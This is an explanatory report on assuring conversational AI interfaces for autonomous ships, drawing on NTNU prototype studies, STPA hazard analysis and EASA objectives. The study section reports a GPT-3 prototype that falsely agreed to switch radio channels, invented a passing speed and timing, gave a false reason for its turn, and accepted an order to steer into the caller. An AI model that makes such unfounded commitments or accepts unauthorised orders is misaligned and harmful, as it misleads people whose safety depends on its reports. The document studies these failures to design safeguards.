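# Assuring conversational interfaces in safety-critical transport, from specification to supervised rollout

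## What a conversational interface does in transport

A conversational interface is software that takes questions in ordinary speech or text and answers in the same form. On an autonomous vehicle, it answers on behalf of the autonomy system, the software that perceives the surroundings, plans the vehicle's movement and controls it. The people asking may be outsiders, such as an officer on a passing ship or an air traffic controller, who cannot see what the autonomy system has planned and may act on the answer within a minute. Researchers have studied the idea most directly at sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) for a ship that can operate to some degree without human action.

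For example, suppose a tanker with an ordinary crew is heading north at 12 knots in coastal waters. An autonomous container ship is approaching from the tanker's port side, heading east at the same speed, and each ship is two nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. Their closest point of approach, the smallest distance they will reach if neither changes course or speed, is zero, because both will arrive at the crossing point in ten minutes. Under the international collision regulations (COLREGs), the container ship must keep clear because it has the tanker on its starboard side. Its autonomy system plans to turn 30 degrees to starboard and pass behind the tanker. The tanker's officer sees only that the ship has not turned yet, and radios to ask what it intends to do.

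### The people and the channels

The officer is the caller, the outside operator who speaks to the interface. The remote operator sits in a control centre ashore, supervises one or more autonomous vehicles and can take over. A vessel traffic service, a shore station that monitors and informs ships in busy waters, may also be listening and may call the ship. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) keeps a human master responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. It also calls for a remote control station from which people can monitor the ship's communications and speak through the ship.

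Without an interface, the remote operator would have to answer the tanker. *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces* (Hodne and Skåden, 2022), a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes a common planning assumption of one operator for six ships. That operator would have to handle radio traffic for all six at once. According to Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, one operator for six ships leaves about ten minutes of attention per ship per hour, and current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed vessel. An interface that handled routine calls would reduce the operator's workload, but the same overloaded operator would have to catch its mistakes.

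Besides using the radio, the tanker's officer can watch the container ship by eye or on radar, and can read its identity, course and speed from its automatic position broadcasts (the Automatic Identification System, AIS). Neither source shows a turn that has not begun. The officer can guess the ship's next move from the COLREGs, but mariners do not always follow them. Hodne and Skåden cite observations near Ålesund in Norway, where ferries often deviated from the rules to stay out of possible collision situations. Some ships with the right to proceed give way to larger ones. Officers commonly settle such cases by asking the other ship over the radio.

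Ships' crews talk to each other and to the shore over VHF radio, which every receiver in range can hear. Radios monitor Channel 16 by default, which is used for distress signals and for opening routine calls. To call a particular ship, an officer can enter its identity number, and digital selective calling then reaches that ship and moves the conversation to a separate channel. In an area covered by a vessel traffic service, most conversation takes place on the station's own channel. Leisure boats may have little more than a VHF radio.

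Standard phrases are fixed wording for radio use, and aviation has its own set. The maritime set, the Standard Marine Communication Phrases, dates from 2001. Almost all merchant officers must know it, but they are not required to use it and mostly don't. Hodne and Skåden report a study by Nilsson of 168 hours of recorded conversation between ships and a vessel traffic service, which found that both the phrases and misunderstandings were rare. They also report an estimate by Ziarati and colleagues that communication problems account for about a third of accidents with human causes. These findings are compatible, because misunderstandings may be rare among calls but still common among accidents. An interface that understood only the standard phrases would fail on much of the real radio traffic.

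Nakilcioglu (2025), in *From Voice to Mutual Understanding*, regards voice radio as essential for as long as crewed and autonomous ships share the water. IALA, the international body for lighthouse and traffic-service authorities, nevertheless describes a move from VHF voice towards digital means in its draft guideline *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships*. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) announces that the VHF data exchange system, a digital successor to AIS, should become an accepted alternative from 2028. Ships could then exchange planned routes as data, but only with other vessels that carry the equipment and take part.

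A conversational interface can also use text. In a ship simulator, Porathe, Eklund and Göransson compared navigational instructions given by voice and by text message, with four watch officers and five cadets. The participants found text less stressful because it did not demand an immediate response, and they could reread it. The sample was small. The researchers recommended text only where time is not critical, so it is probably unsuitable for a crossing ten minutes from collision.

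### The path of a call

The officer's question passes through seven stages before an answer comes back.

1. The ship's receiver picks up the speech, along with static, engine noise and whatever accent the officer has.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. An error at this stage, such as a wrong ship's name, carries into everything that follows.
3. The interface interprets the text as a question it can handle, in this case one about the container ship's next manoeuvre. On an open channel it must also settle whether the officer was addressing this ship at all.
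4. The interface fetches the matching data from the autonomy system: a turn of 30 degrees to starboard, when it will begin, and the resulting passing distance.
5. A language model drafts an answer in words, ideally close to the standard phrases.
6. The answer check automatically compares the draft with the autonomy system's data before anything goes out. If the draft has "port" where the plan has "starboard", the check stops it.
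7. Speech synthesis turns the approved text into a spoken reply over the radio. The officer may then give a readback, which means repeating a received message so that its sender can correct errors.

Published designs divide the work differently. Nakilcioglu groups it into four modules, from sensory input to the broadcast of a response. Lee, Zaman and Kim, at Samsung Heavy Industries and Chungnam National University in South Korea, connect speech-to-text software, a language model and text-to-speech software. Hodne and Skåden use McTear's general scheme, which has six functions: speech recognition, language understanding, dialogue management, communication with an external system, response generation and speech output. The scheme describes how to hold a conversation but has no step for checking answers. It may be enough for tasks such as booking a train ticket.

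Some wrong answers will get past any answer check. The residual error rate is the share of all drafted answers that are wrong and still reach the caller. If the model drafts 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, and the check stops 30 of those 40, then 10 wrong answers reach callers and the residual error rate is 1 percent.

### Why fluent text can be false

A large language model produces text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next, which it learns to do by training on a very large body of writing. Hodne and Skåden used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, which they describe as aiming for a "plausible completion" of whatever text it receives. When somebody asks about a ship's intentions in a crossing, "I will alter course to starboard and pass astern of you" is a plausible completion because it is the sort of thing officers say, whether or not the autonomy system has planned that turn.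 The listener can't tell from the wording whether the sentence is true, since the model composes true and false sentences by the same procedure.

Designers can make correct answers more likely by including the autonomy system's data in the text the model receives. The model may still misread a figure or make up an answer that the data don't contain. In *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype that was not connected to an autonomy system, and named the lack of a connection as a cause of its inaccurate answers. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, but even a better model could not reliably state the ship's plan without the ship's data.

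### Inform, advise, agree, act

An interface that only reports a plan needs far less authority than one that takes orders. Four functions are worth keeping apart.

| Function | What the interface does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Reports the ship's state or plan | It tells the tanker that the container ship will turn to starboard and pass behind |
| Advise | Recommends an action to the caller | It recommends that the tanker keep its course and speed |
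| Agree to a request | Commits the ship to something the caller has asked for | The officer asks for a passing distance of one mile, and the interface accepts |
| Act on an instruction | Passes an order to the autonomy system, which changes the ship's movement | A vessel traffic service orders the ship to wait outside a channel, and the ship slows down |

Seafarers already make similar distinctions. Their standard phrases include eight message markers, which a speaker can put before a message to show what kind it is: instruction, advice, warning, information, question, answer, request or intention. A listener who hears "intention" knows that the speaker is announcing a plan, not telling anyone else what to do.

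To inform, the interface needs accurate, current data about its own ship. *VTS-LLM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with the same function for vessel traffic service staff on shore. It turns an operator's question about risky vessels into a database query, so the result comes from stored records. To advise, the interface would also have to know things about the caller's ship, such as its draught or a steering fault, that the autonomy system may be unable to sense. To make agreements, it needs a connection back into the planning software. If it accepts a one-mile passing distance and the plan does not change, it has given the caller false information about what its ship will do. To act on instructions, it must also establish who is speaking, since an ordinary voice on an open channel does not prove the speaker's identity.

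The inform function can cause harm even though it controls nothing. In the crossing example, if the interface wrongly answers that the container ship will keep its course and speed, the tanker's officer concludes that the other ship will not give way and halves the tanker's speed to let it go ahead. The autonomy system then makes its planned turn to pass behind the tanker. Had the tanker held its speed, the two ships would have passed about 0.73 nautical miles apart. At half speed, the tanker is still in the water the container ship is heading for, and the distance shrinks to about 0.20 nautical miles, or 375 metres. (The calculation assumes that both manoeuvres take effect at once, which is impossible for real ships.) A competent autonomy system would detect the tanker slowing and plan again, but with less time and less room. Crews of other ships on the channel have also heard the false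 answer and may have changed course because of it.

### Terms for testing and approval

Verification is one of several terms that engineers and regulators use for showing that a system is fit for use. The MASS Code defines it as testing and evaluation to prove that a ship and its systems meet the technical requirements at a particular stage of development. To verify the container ship's interface, engineers might replay 1,000 recorded questions about passing distance and compare each answer with the autonomy system's figure.

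In the Code, validation means testing and evaluation to prove that the ship and its systems are effective, dependable and safe in real-world operation, including abnormal and adverse conditions. For a conversational interface, the test might be whether officers on working bridges understand its answers through static in heavy traffic and then manoeuvre safely. An interface can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, the answer "zero point seven miles" matches the data exactly but leaves the officer unsure whether the ship will pass ahead or astern. Before callers hear any replies, shadow operation supplies some of the evidence by running the interface on live traffic and recording its answers without sending them.

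Certification is an authority's formal confirmation that a system meets a set of rules. Under the MASS Code, the state whose flag a ship flies, or an organisation that state recognises, surveys the ship and then issues a MASS Safety Certificate. The Code has applied since 1 July 2026 but is not binding. IMO expects a mandatory version to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

The applicant has to give reasons as well as test results to the authority. An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For instance, the operator of a driverless metro line might claim that spoken answers from its trains will not mislead staff working on the track. It could then divide that claim into smaller ones about hearing, data and wording, and attach test records to each.

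The limits of the "stated use" form the operating domain, which covers the places, traffic, weather and message types for which the interface is approved. An interface for a small cargo aircraft might be approved to answer questions about the aircraft's position, in English and in daylight, at three named airports. The nearest term in the Code is "operational design domain", and under the Code an autonomous system should detect whether it is still inside its own. For a conversational interface, this includes recognising questions it is not approved to answer, which is harder than measuring wind speed.

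### Where the proposal came from

Porathe, a professor of design at NTNU, argued in a 2019 discussion paper that an autonomous ship should identify itself as autonomous. He wanted other seafarers to be able to "look into the mind" of the ship, to see whether it had detected them and what it was going to do. He proposed displays of planned routes and lights on the ship's superstructure. In a thesis Porathe co-supervised, Hodne and Skåden proposed that seafarers and the ship talk to each other, and they tried a prototype with ship officers and vessel traffic service operators. In late August 2025 the company Marine AI began a programme, with British defence funding, to let uncrewed vessels talk to other ships. Sea trials are planned off Plymouth and Portsmouth, according to SWZ|Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025).

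Research around the proposal is still thin. Zhang and colleagues searched four databases for work on transparency in autonomous ships from 2015 to March 2025, found 213 records, and kept 100 after removing duplicates and studies outside their scope. Much of the work they reviewed involved concepts, prototypes or simulations, with little evidence from ships in service. They found that explanations improve people's understanding of an automated system more consistently than their trust in it. On conversation, they describe a voice-prompt system that improved novice navigators' awareness and decisions in a simulator. That system helped the person steering, so it provides little evidence about conversation with an outside caller. The shortage is partly due to the search terms, which covered human-machine interfaces and explainability but not radio or speech.

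At airports without a control tower, pilots announce their positions and intentions to one another on a shared frequency. International Cessna 120-140 Association's *Autonomous aircraft tune in to CTAF* describes a Georgia Tech team's system that turns these calls into text, interprets the likely intent and uses it to predict where nearby aircraft will go. The researchers worked from recorded calls and flight data at an airport in Pennsylvania. Pilots would not have to change how they talk.

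On the road, the nearest counterpart is a police officer telling a driverless car blocked by an accident to cross into the oncoming lane. The officer has authority, but obeying means breaking an ordinary traffic rule. Zhang and colleagues see common difficulties in supervising highly automated ships, aircraft and road vehicles, including confusion about which mode the machine is in and pressure when a person has to take over. They think ships differ because one remote operator may be watching several vessels over a slow or failing link, and because what the COLREGs require in mixed traffic depends so much on the circumstances.

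## What happened when seafarers questioned a simulated autonomous ship

In two studies at NTNU, seafarers talked to a simulated autonomous ship. Hodne and Skåden ran the first for their 2022 thesis, with nine participants using a chat window. They and three colleagues ran the second, published in 2024, in a ship simulator, where they compared a voice interface with a human officer. Both prototypes could hold a sensible conversation, but neither was connected to an autonomy system, so their answers were not based on what a ship was doing.

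### The 2022 prototype

Hodne and Skåden first spent most of a working day observing the bridge of a large Norwegian ferry and most of a shift observing the control room of a vessel traffic service. The ferry's two captains said they seldom needed to talk to other ships, because a ship's movement usually makes its intention clear. They ranked movement first among ways to avoid a collision, radio second and the horn last. The control room depended far more on speech. At least two misunderstandings occurred during the visit, and misunderstandings happened there every day, especially with officers who were not native English speakers.

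The two then built a web page that showed a still picture of an electronic chart with a chat window on top. Participants could type or speak, and could correct the transcript of their speech before sending it. Replies were text only. The page also had a button for calling the remote operator, but it did nothing.

GPT-3 generated the replies. Hodne and Skåden set its "temperature", which controls how random the word choice is, to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 to get reliable rather than creative answers. They also set a penalty that pushes the model towards new topics, because they reasoned that anyone who repeats a question did not get a good enough answer the first time.

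The researchers wrote a description of the situation by hand to stand in for an autonomy system. The model received this description with every question, along with the conversation so far. For the ship officers, the description introduced a "serious and intelligent" captain on a ship named Automat Express, and gave the ship's destination (Rotterdam), arrival time and identity number. It stated that the captain's ship was on a collision course with the user's ship, was "turning 250 degrees west", and would slow down and pass behind. Six sample exchanges then showed the model how to reply.

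In the researchers' own trials with shorter descriptions, the method worked well. The model gave the ship's destination in English and in Chinese, explained that the ship was slowing to let another ship go first, and told a port authority that the cargo was timber. The descriptions contained all the facts needed for those answers, but the participants asked about things that the descriptions left out.

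### Two scenarios from real accidents

The nine participants, all Norwegian, were seven ship officers and two vessel traffic service operators. Three of the officers had less than five years' experience, and the more senior operator had at least fifteen. Each joined a video call alone, opened the web page on their own computer, and thought aloud while working through a single scenario.

The officers' scenario was based on a fatal collision on 13 December 2021. The 90-metre cargo ship Scot Carrier was sailing through fog near the Danish island of Bornholm. After passing a shallow, it made a routine turn to starboard to follow its route and hit the 55-metre barge Karin Høj. Hodne and Skåden moved the encounter to the Oslofjord and replaced Scot Carrier with Automat Express. Each officer was on Karin Høj and had to avoid a collision, using whatever the web page offered.

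The researchers based the operators' scenario on the 2011 grounding of the container ship Godafoss off southern Norway, which followed a misunderstanding of the pilot's instruction. They kept the narrow waters and added a second ship, Empress, partly hidden behind a skerry (a small rocky island). The operator had to warn Automat Express about Empress.

### The conversations

Some exchanges went as planned. Officer 5 asked Automat Express what it intended to do, and it replied that it would slow down and pass behind him. He called the answer perfectly sufficient. The second operator also needed only one message, which told the ship to reduce speed and meet Empress south of the skerry. The reply confirmed both instructions and gave a speed of 4 knots, a figure from the researchers' description.

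Officer 1 began as he would have on the radio, calling the ship three times on Channel 16 and asking it to move to Channel 80. The interface replied that it would switch. The prototype had no radio, so nothing changed, but he thought it might have switched channels in the background. The language model should not have produced a reply agreeing to something the prototype could not do. At sea, an officer who believed that reply would switch to Channel 80 and be unable to reach the ship.

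He then asked whether Automat Express planned to moor at a place called Mølen. The interface replied that the ship did not and would continue on its current course and speed, which contradicted the plan to slow down and pass behind him. He asked how fast the ship would be going when it passed, and the interface answered 5 knots. He promised to hold his own course and speed until it had gone by, and the interface thanked him and added that it would pass in about ten minutes. The model had made up both figures, which were not in the researchers' description, and the officer had relied partly on the first in making his promise.

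Next he tried the speech button, which worked well for him, and asked why the ship was changing course. It answered that it was doing so to avoid a collision. He asked twice more and got almost the same sentence each time. He laughed, but he was also annoyed, and compared the exchange to talking to a child having a tantrum. Hodne and Skåden suspected that sending the earlier messages back to the model with each new question had made it more likely to repeat itself, though they did not test this.

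The answer was also false. The turn had put the two ships on a collision course, and the plan for avoiding the collision was to slow down. Here the error began in the description, which mentioned the turn and the danger but gave no reason for the turn. The model then gave the danger as the reason. Three other officers met versions of the same error. One of them, officer 6, warned that a turn to 250 degrees would make the ship hit him, and the model replied that the ship was turning to 250 degrees to avoid collision. Officer 1 eventually worked out the real reason by asking for the ship's destination and then whether it would continue west to Rotterdam.

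Speech recognition caused a different problem. When Officer 3 tried to tell the ship that a course of 250 degrees would not be advisable, the software transcribed the number as "2250", although compass courses only go up to 360. The language model then misinterpreted his warning against the course as a recommendation to follow it, and its reply thanked him for the advice and said the ship would steer 2250.

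Officer 4 wanted a closest point of approach of 0.3 nautical miles. Speech recognition turned this into 70.3, and the interface replied that it would turn to port and keep 70.3 nautical miles away. That is 130 kilometres, about as far as a VHF call carries by the thesis's figures, and the two ships were about to collide. No part of the prototype after speech recognition compared the number with the distance between the ships. Officer 4 had earlier typed the letter x because he did not know the distances, and the interface had replied that it would stay x nautical miles away. The 70.3 reply repeated the figure, as a readback would, so he had a chance to notice the mistake. The first vessel traffic service operator avoided such errors by correcting his transcript before he sent it, which a caller on VHF radio can't do.

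After receiving a satisfactory first answer, Officer 5 began giving orders. He told the ship to change course to port, and then to steer 280 degrees at maximum speed. Both times the interface replied that the ship would do so. He laughed and said he had indirectly told Automat Express to crash into him. The language model had accepted an order that contradicted the plan it had stated earlier, and no other part of the prototype could compare the new course with the traffic. The order would have been dangerous if the ship's autonomy system had obeyed such messages. Because the prototype did not control the steering, any harm would have come from an officer relying on the false reply.

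### Why the participants held back

After the task, the researchers asked open questions about whether participants felt in control and knew what Automat Express would do. They concluded that everyone except officer 6 had gained a "perceived" situational awareness, meaning a sense of what was around them and what would happen next. This is a low bar, since it was met by officer 3, who said he was satisfied with the last answer he received but had a bad gut feeling and would have prepared to steer hard to starboard. Nobody scored the participants' understanding against the facts of the scenario, so a participant who believed a false answer could still count as aware.

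Participants then filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of ten statements that gives a score from 0 to 100. The average was 67.5, which Hodne and Skåden call fair. Eight of the nine scores lay between 60 and 77.5, and the ninth was 35. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 4. They agreed most strongly that most people would learn the system very quickly (an average of 3.22), while their confidence in using it averaged 2, the middle of the scale. The questionnaire measures ease of use, so a system that invents a passing speed can still score well.

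Almost every participant worried about relying on the ship's answers, even when the answers made sense. Officers 2, 4 and 5 were mostly satisfied with a reply but would have watched the ship to see whether its actions matched the reply. Officer 1 missed the assurance of a human voice. Officer 7 found the answers too vague and wanted to know exactly what manoeuvre the ship was making. Officer 3 was troubled by how easily he had got the ship to change course, even though fog would have kept him from seeing what else was near it. He wanted confirmation from a human, though he couldn't say for certain what made a human more trustworthy.

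Six of the nine seafarers either pressed the non-working button for the remote operator or named the operator as somebody they would call. The proposed interface is meant to reduce the operator's workload, but if callers treat it as an obstacle to reaching a human, the operator may get as many calls as before, from people who are already confused.

Some of the reluctance had little to do with AI. Participants generally preferred speaking to typing, and officer 7 would rather have sounded the ship's horn than written a message. Four of the seven officers said they would probably slow down whatever the other ship did. Officers 6 and 7 thought the rules required Automat Express to give way, but officer 4 argued that in fog he had no right of way either. If each ship slows down to let the other go first, they may remain on a collision course, so a reliable answer about the other ship's intentions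 would have been useful even to officers who did not want to ask.

Seafarers' doubts also extend beyond this prototype. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) presents twelve concerns from a survey it describes as the largest of its kind in the world. The first is the need for reliable automation under human control. One respondent did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it took the "bad weather route" that crewed ships take. A conversational interface could tell him which route the ship had chosen, but it couldn't make the autonomy system choose the one he expected.

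### How far nine conversations can be taken

One conversation is enough to show that the prototype would accept an order to steer into the caller, but a study of nine people can't show how often such faults would occur. One participant in nine, or 11 percent, gained no sense of what was going on. Even for a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around that figure runs from 0.3 to 48 percent. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited participants through partners of their own research centre. The participants were also competent in English, so the study offers little evidence about the callers involved in the control room's daily misunderstandings.

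GPT-3 could answer the same question differently on different occasions, and each participant did the recorded task once. The conversations therefore show what the prototype could produce, but not how typical they were.

The static chart is a more serious limitation, because the participants' main safeguard was to watch the other ship, which never moved on the web page. The study could not show whether an officer who believed a false answer would notice in time that the ship was doing something else, or what the officer would do next. Several participants asked for basic information missing from the chart, such as how long they had before the collision. Participants worked from home or an office, with different microphones and no radar. This equipment may have caused some of the speech errors, and the study did not measure the error rate of speech recognition over VHF.

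The study also didn't compare the AI with a human officer. Everyone knew in advance that they were talking to an AI, and some of them might have watched a human officer's ship just as carefully. Hodne and Skåden acknowledged these limitations, described the prototype as a proof of concept, and recommended future tests in a simulator or on a real ship, with the same equipment for everybody and a direct comparison with VHF.

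### The 2024 comparison with a human officer

Hodne and colleagues followed part of that advice in a ship simulator experiment. Boerger (2025) reports in *AI in marine radio* that the new prototype combined several AI models and replied in speech, and that the researchers compared it with a human ship's officer in the same scenario and used surveys to measure trust.

The interface answered questions coherently, but the results indicated that it was less trustworthy to deal with than the human officer. Boerger describes it as "much less" trusted, which is stronger than the wording in the paper's abstract. Hodne and colleagues name three main causes.

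1. The interface had no connection to an autonomy system, and gave inaccurate and incorrect answers as a result.
2. Its speech lacked intonation and other human qualities.
3. People perceived it as unable to collaborate.

The missing connection makes the lower trust scores on the questionnaire look reasonable, because an officer would be wrong to trust such an interface as much as a competent colleague. It would be a poor outcome if designers raised the trust score without changing the answers.

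After the 2022 tests, Hodne and Skåden thought that text alone was part of the problem, and recommended speech as the main channel with text as confirmation. The later prototype used speech, but a gap in trust remained. Better intonation might narrow that gap and may also make replies easier to follow, but it would raise trust in false answers as much as in true ones.

The complaint about collaboration may be compatible with the thesis, in which officers found that the ship accepted their instructions far too readily, because accepting an instruction without changing the ship's plan is not collaboration. An interface could also fail in the opposite way, by restating a fixed plan whatever the caller proposes, as Automat Express did when officer 7 asked whether he could keep his course.

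The three causes are the researchers' explanation of the result. A human officer differs from the interface in accuracy, voice and ability to negotiate, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Experimenters would have to vary each one separately, for instance by giving the same human voice to one interface with accurate data and another without. A difference in trust also doesn't show that either group of conversations led to safer manoeuvres. Hodne and colleagues end by proposing how to develop and introduce such interfaces safely, and Boerger reports that they think wide use should wait until the system is as safe as conventionally crewed ships.

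### What a stronger model would change

Hodne and Skåden noted in 2022 that newer models had already surpassed GPT-3. GPT-3's mistakes are a poor guide to how often a current model would make the same ones. A 2026 model would be much more likely to recognise that 2250 is not a compass course, that "not advisable" is a warning, and that x is not a distance. It would probably question a passing distance of 70.3 nautical miles and give a more helpful response the third time someone asked why. Better speech recognition would keep some of the wrong numbers from reaching the model, although radio noise would remain a separate problem.

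Fixing the empty promise to change channel requires a link to the radio. Without one, a stronger model might say that it could not switch, provided its instructions made clear that it had no control of a radio. The passing speed and the ten minutes present a similar problem. If nobody gives the model these figures, its best answer is that it does not have them. That would be better than an invented number, since the officer could then slow down or call the remote operator, but he would still lack the information he asked for.

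The false reason for the turn is partly a data problem too. The autonomy system would have a planned route with a turn in it, but a hand-written summary that leaves out the route can lead even a good model to guess. Hodne and Skåden called their interface "but a messenger" and warned that with poor data it could be worse than no communication. They said they had not worked out how to translate sensor data into text automatically. According to SWZ Maritime, Marine AI's British programme aims for an autonomy system that can itself understand and produce natural language. Such a design could provide the link between data and language if its spoken answers draw on the same data used to steer the vessel.

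Officer 5's order falls between the two groups. A current model would have a good chance of refusing to steer into the caller at full speed, because the danger is plain from the conversation. Officer 4's request to turn to port is harder to judge. If fog hid a third vessel on that side, a model without the autonomy system's picture of the traffic could not tell from his words whether to agree.

Many of GPT-3's errors were easy to notice. The course of 2250 degrees and the repeated explanations made the officers wary, but the speed of 5 knots sounded plausible, and officer 1 promised to hold his course after hearing it. A stronger model that still lacked a connection would make fewer absurd errors, so callers would have less warning of the plausible ones.

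## Specifying what the interface may say and agree to

A specification for a conversational interface lists the messages it may send, the conditions for sending each one, and limits that a tester can measure. The NTNU prototype had no such limits, and it agreed to an order that would have steered the ship into the caller. A specification could require any passing distance in a reply to be within 0.1 nautical miles of the autonomy system's figure. A tester can check this by replaying recorded questions and counting the failures. A rule that "the interface shall be truthful" would not have helped much, because a tester cannot measure it.

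### From a hazard to a requirement

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an established four-step method of hazard analysis. Its standard reference is the *STPA Handbook* by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018). The method is based on the view that an accident can happen without any part failing, when people and machines act on incorrect information about each other. A conversational interface could cause such an accident while working as designed.

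1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a collision, and the hazard is two ships coming closer than a safe distance.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. In the crossing from the first section, the officer steers the tanker, the autonomy system steers the container ship, and the remote operator can overrule the autonomy system. The interface steers nothing, but the officer steers partly on what it reports.
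3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. It may be absent when someone needs it, present when it does harm, too early or too late, or cut off too soon.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In strict STPA terms, the interface's report is feedback to the officer, and the officer's manoeuvre is the control action, but analysts can still apply the questions in step 3 to each message. For example, asking about a message being cut off helps them find a fault that is easy to overlook. If the radio drops out halfway through "I will alter course after you have passed", the officer hears only "I will alter course".

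The table applies the method to the crossing. The limits are illustrative, and a real project would have to justify its own.

| Fault | Misleading message and harm | Possible cause | Required behaviour | Limit to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "I will keep my course and speed." The tanker slows down and ends up in the container ship's new path | The interface reads out the present course as if it were the plan | Take every statement about future movement from the current plan | No reply contradicts the planned direction of turn |
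| Late | A correct answer arrives after the officer has started another manoeuvre | A slow language model or a busy channel | Acknowledge the call, then answer or hand over | Acknowledgement within 5 seconds, answer within 20 |
| Missing | Silence. The officer assumes nobody is in charge and turns across the ship's path | A dead transmitter, or a question the interface did not recognise | Detect the failure and alert the remote operator | Alert within 10 seconds |
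| Ambiguous | "I will pass clear of you." The officer cannot tell whether the ship will pass ahead or behind | The wording leaves out the side | Give the direction of turn, the side and the distance | At least 19 of 20 officers in a trial describe the manoeuvre correctly |
| Misaddressed | "I will pass behind you." A third ship takes the message as meant for itself | The reply contains no names | Begin with the names of both ships | Both names in every reply |

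Some limits on what the interface may say follow from geometry. In the crossing, both ships are two nautical miles from the crossing point, and a 30-degree turn by the container ship gives a passing distance of 0.73 nautical miles. If the ship turns later, the passing distance is 0.366 times each ship's remaining distance to the crossing point. Each ship covers 0.2 nautical miles a minute, so each minute of delay reduces the passing distance by about 0.073 nautical miles, or 136 metres. If the interface has told the tanker "0.7 miles" and the autonomy system then postpones the turn, a permitted error of 0.1 nautical miles gives the interface about 80 seconds to correct itself before its earlier answer breaks the requirement.

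STPA doesn't estimate how likely each fault is, and its results depend on how well the analysts know the work. A team with no experience of a ship's bridge might never consider that a third ship could answer a call meant for another ship because the call said only "you". Records of past calls and trials with officers can fill some of those gaps.

### What to fix for each type of message

A requirement such as "take the answer from the current plan" works only if the interface and the autonomy system define "plan", "distance" and "now" the same way. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a specification of the boundary between a neural network and the conventional software around it should cover more than the output format. It should also settle the vocabulary, coordinates and units, how long information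 stays valid, how uncertain it is, where it came from, and what happens when something is unknown. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trials of the idea.

The paper's example is a camera system that reports a pedestrian. The system should also report its evidence, how uncertain it is, where and for how long the report is valid, and the conditions under which it is reliable. On a ship, the phrase "passing at seven" needs similar detail, because seven could mean tenths of a nautical mile, which mariners call cables, or whole miles, and the distance could be to the ship's bow or to its radar antenna.

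Zheng and colleagues recommend writing these terms as a contract with two parts. The first lists assumptions, for example that the autonomy system's data are less than two seconds old and that radio noise is below a certain level. The second lists what the component should deliver if the assumptions hold, such as a reply within 20 seconds. If an assumption fails, the component should report that its answer is unknown or degraded instead of passing on a guess. They would let a language model help draft these contracts but not approve them.

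For the interface, a specification could set out three types of message as follows. The figures are again illustrative.

| | Report of the ship's plan | Reply to a request | Reply to an instruction from an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted content | Turn, change of speed, passing side and distance | Received, accepted or unable, or a counter-offer | Received, then the remote operator's decision |
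| Data source | The current plan | The planner's test of the request | The remote operator, who sees the planner's test |
| Maximum age of data | 2 seconds | 2 seconds at the moment of acceptance | 2 seconds at the moment of acceptance |
| Wording | "Intention", then the manoeuvre | "Request received", then the result | "Instruction received", then the result |
| Response time | 20 seconds | 5 seconds to acknowledge, 30 to decide | 5 seconds to acknowledge, 60 to decide |
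| Under uncertainty | State what is unknown and give no figure for it | Ask the caller to repeat the doubtful part | Ask for a repeat and keep to the current plan |
| Handover to the remote operator | No valid plan, or the caller repeats the question | The caller rejects two offers, or no safe option exists | Always |

The two ships in the crossing approach each other at about 17 knots, so a 20-second wait for a response brings them 175 metres closer and a 60-second wait more than 500 metres. Such waits are acceptable ten minutes before the closest point of approach but not two minutes before it, so the response-time limits could shrink as the time left decreases.

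The table has no column for advice to the caller because the simplest safe rule is to forbid it. For example, "Keep your course and speed" could be bad advice for a ship about to run aground.

The list of permitted messages must include "I don't know", so that the language model has something truthful to send when data are missing. It also needs a message for when the planner has not yet chosen between two manoeuvres, such as "I have not decided. I will call you within one minute", which lets the officer slow down in the meantime. An operator with six ships may already be talking to somebody else when the interface tries to hand over a call, so the specification must also provide a truthful message for when nobody picks up. The interface could send "No operator is available. I am keeping my course and speed", provided that the ship is doing so.

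The interface also needs a rule for statements it has already made. A true answer can become false a minute later when the autonomy system detects a fishing boat and replans. The interface would have to record what it has told each caller, compare that record with every new plan, and send a correction when the difference exceeds the permitted error. Without the record, every reply could pass its test while the officer was still relying on one that was no longer true.

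### EASA's objectives for spoken language

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper contains six objectives for systems that use natural speech, numbered HF-10 to HF-15 (HF stands for human factors). EASA wrote them for the system's own user, such as a pilot working with an AI assistant in the cockpit. They need some adapting for a caller on another ship, who has had no training on the system and did not choose to use it.

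Under HF-10, the system should process what the user asks and show that it has acknowledged the user's intention. EASA adds that users should be able to detect an erroneous interpretation easily. On the radio, that means repeating the request so that the user can hear any mistake. If speech recognition had turned 0.3 nautical miles into 70.3, a reply of "Understood" would hide the error.

The next two objectives cover the user's mistakes. HF-11 is about misunderstanding, in which the listener misses part of the literal meaning, for instance because static covered the word "not". HF-12 is about misinterpretation, in which the listener understands the words but infers something the speaker didn't intend. An officer who hears "I will turn to starboard" might assume that the ship will turn now, when the plan is to turn in four minutes. The system should detect both problems from what the user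 says or does next. One sign that EASA lists is several requests for the same thing within a short time. The NTNU officer who asked three times why the ship was turning showed this sign.

EASA also expects the system to monitor the user's actions on the controls. The interface has no access to the tanker's controls, but the autonomy system can track the tanker's movement. If the interface has told the officer that the container ship will pass behind, and the tanker then slows sharply, the interface should treat this as a sign of a likely misunderstanding and call again.

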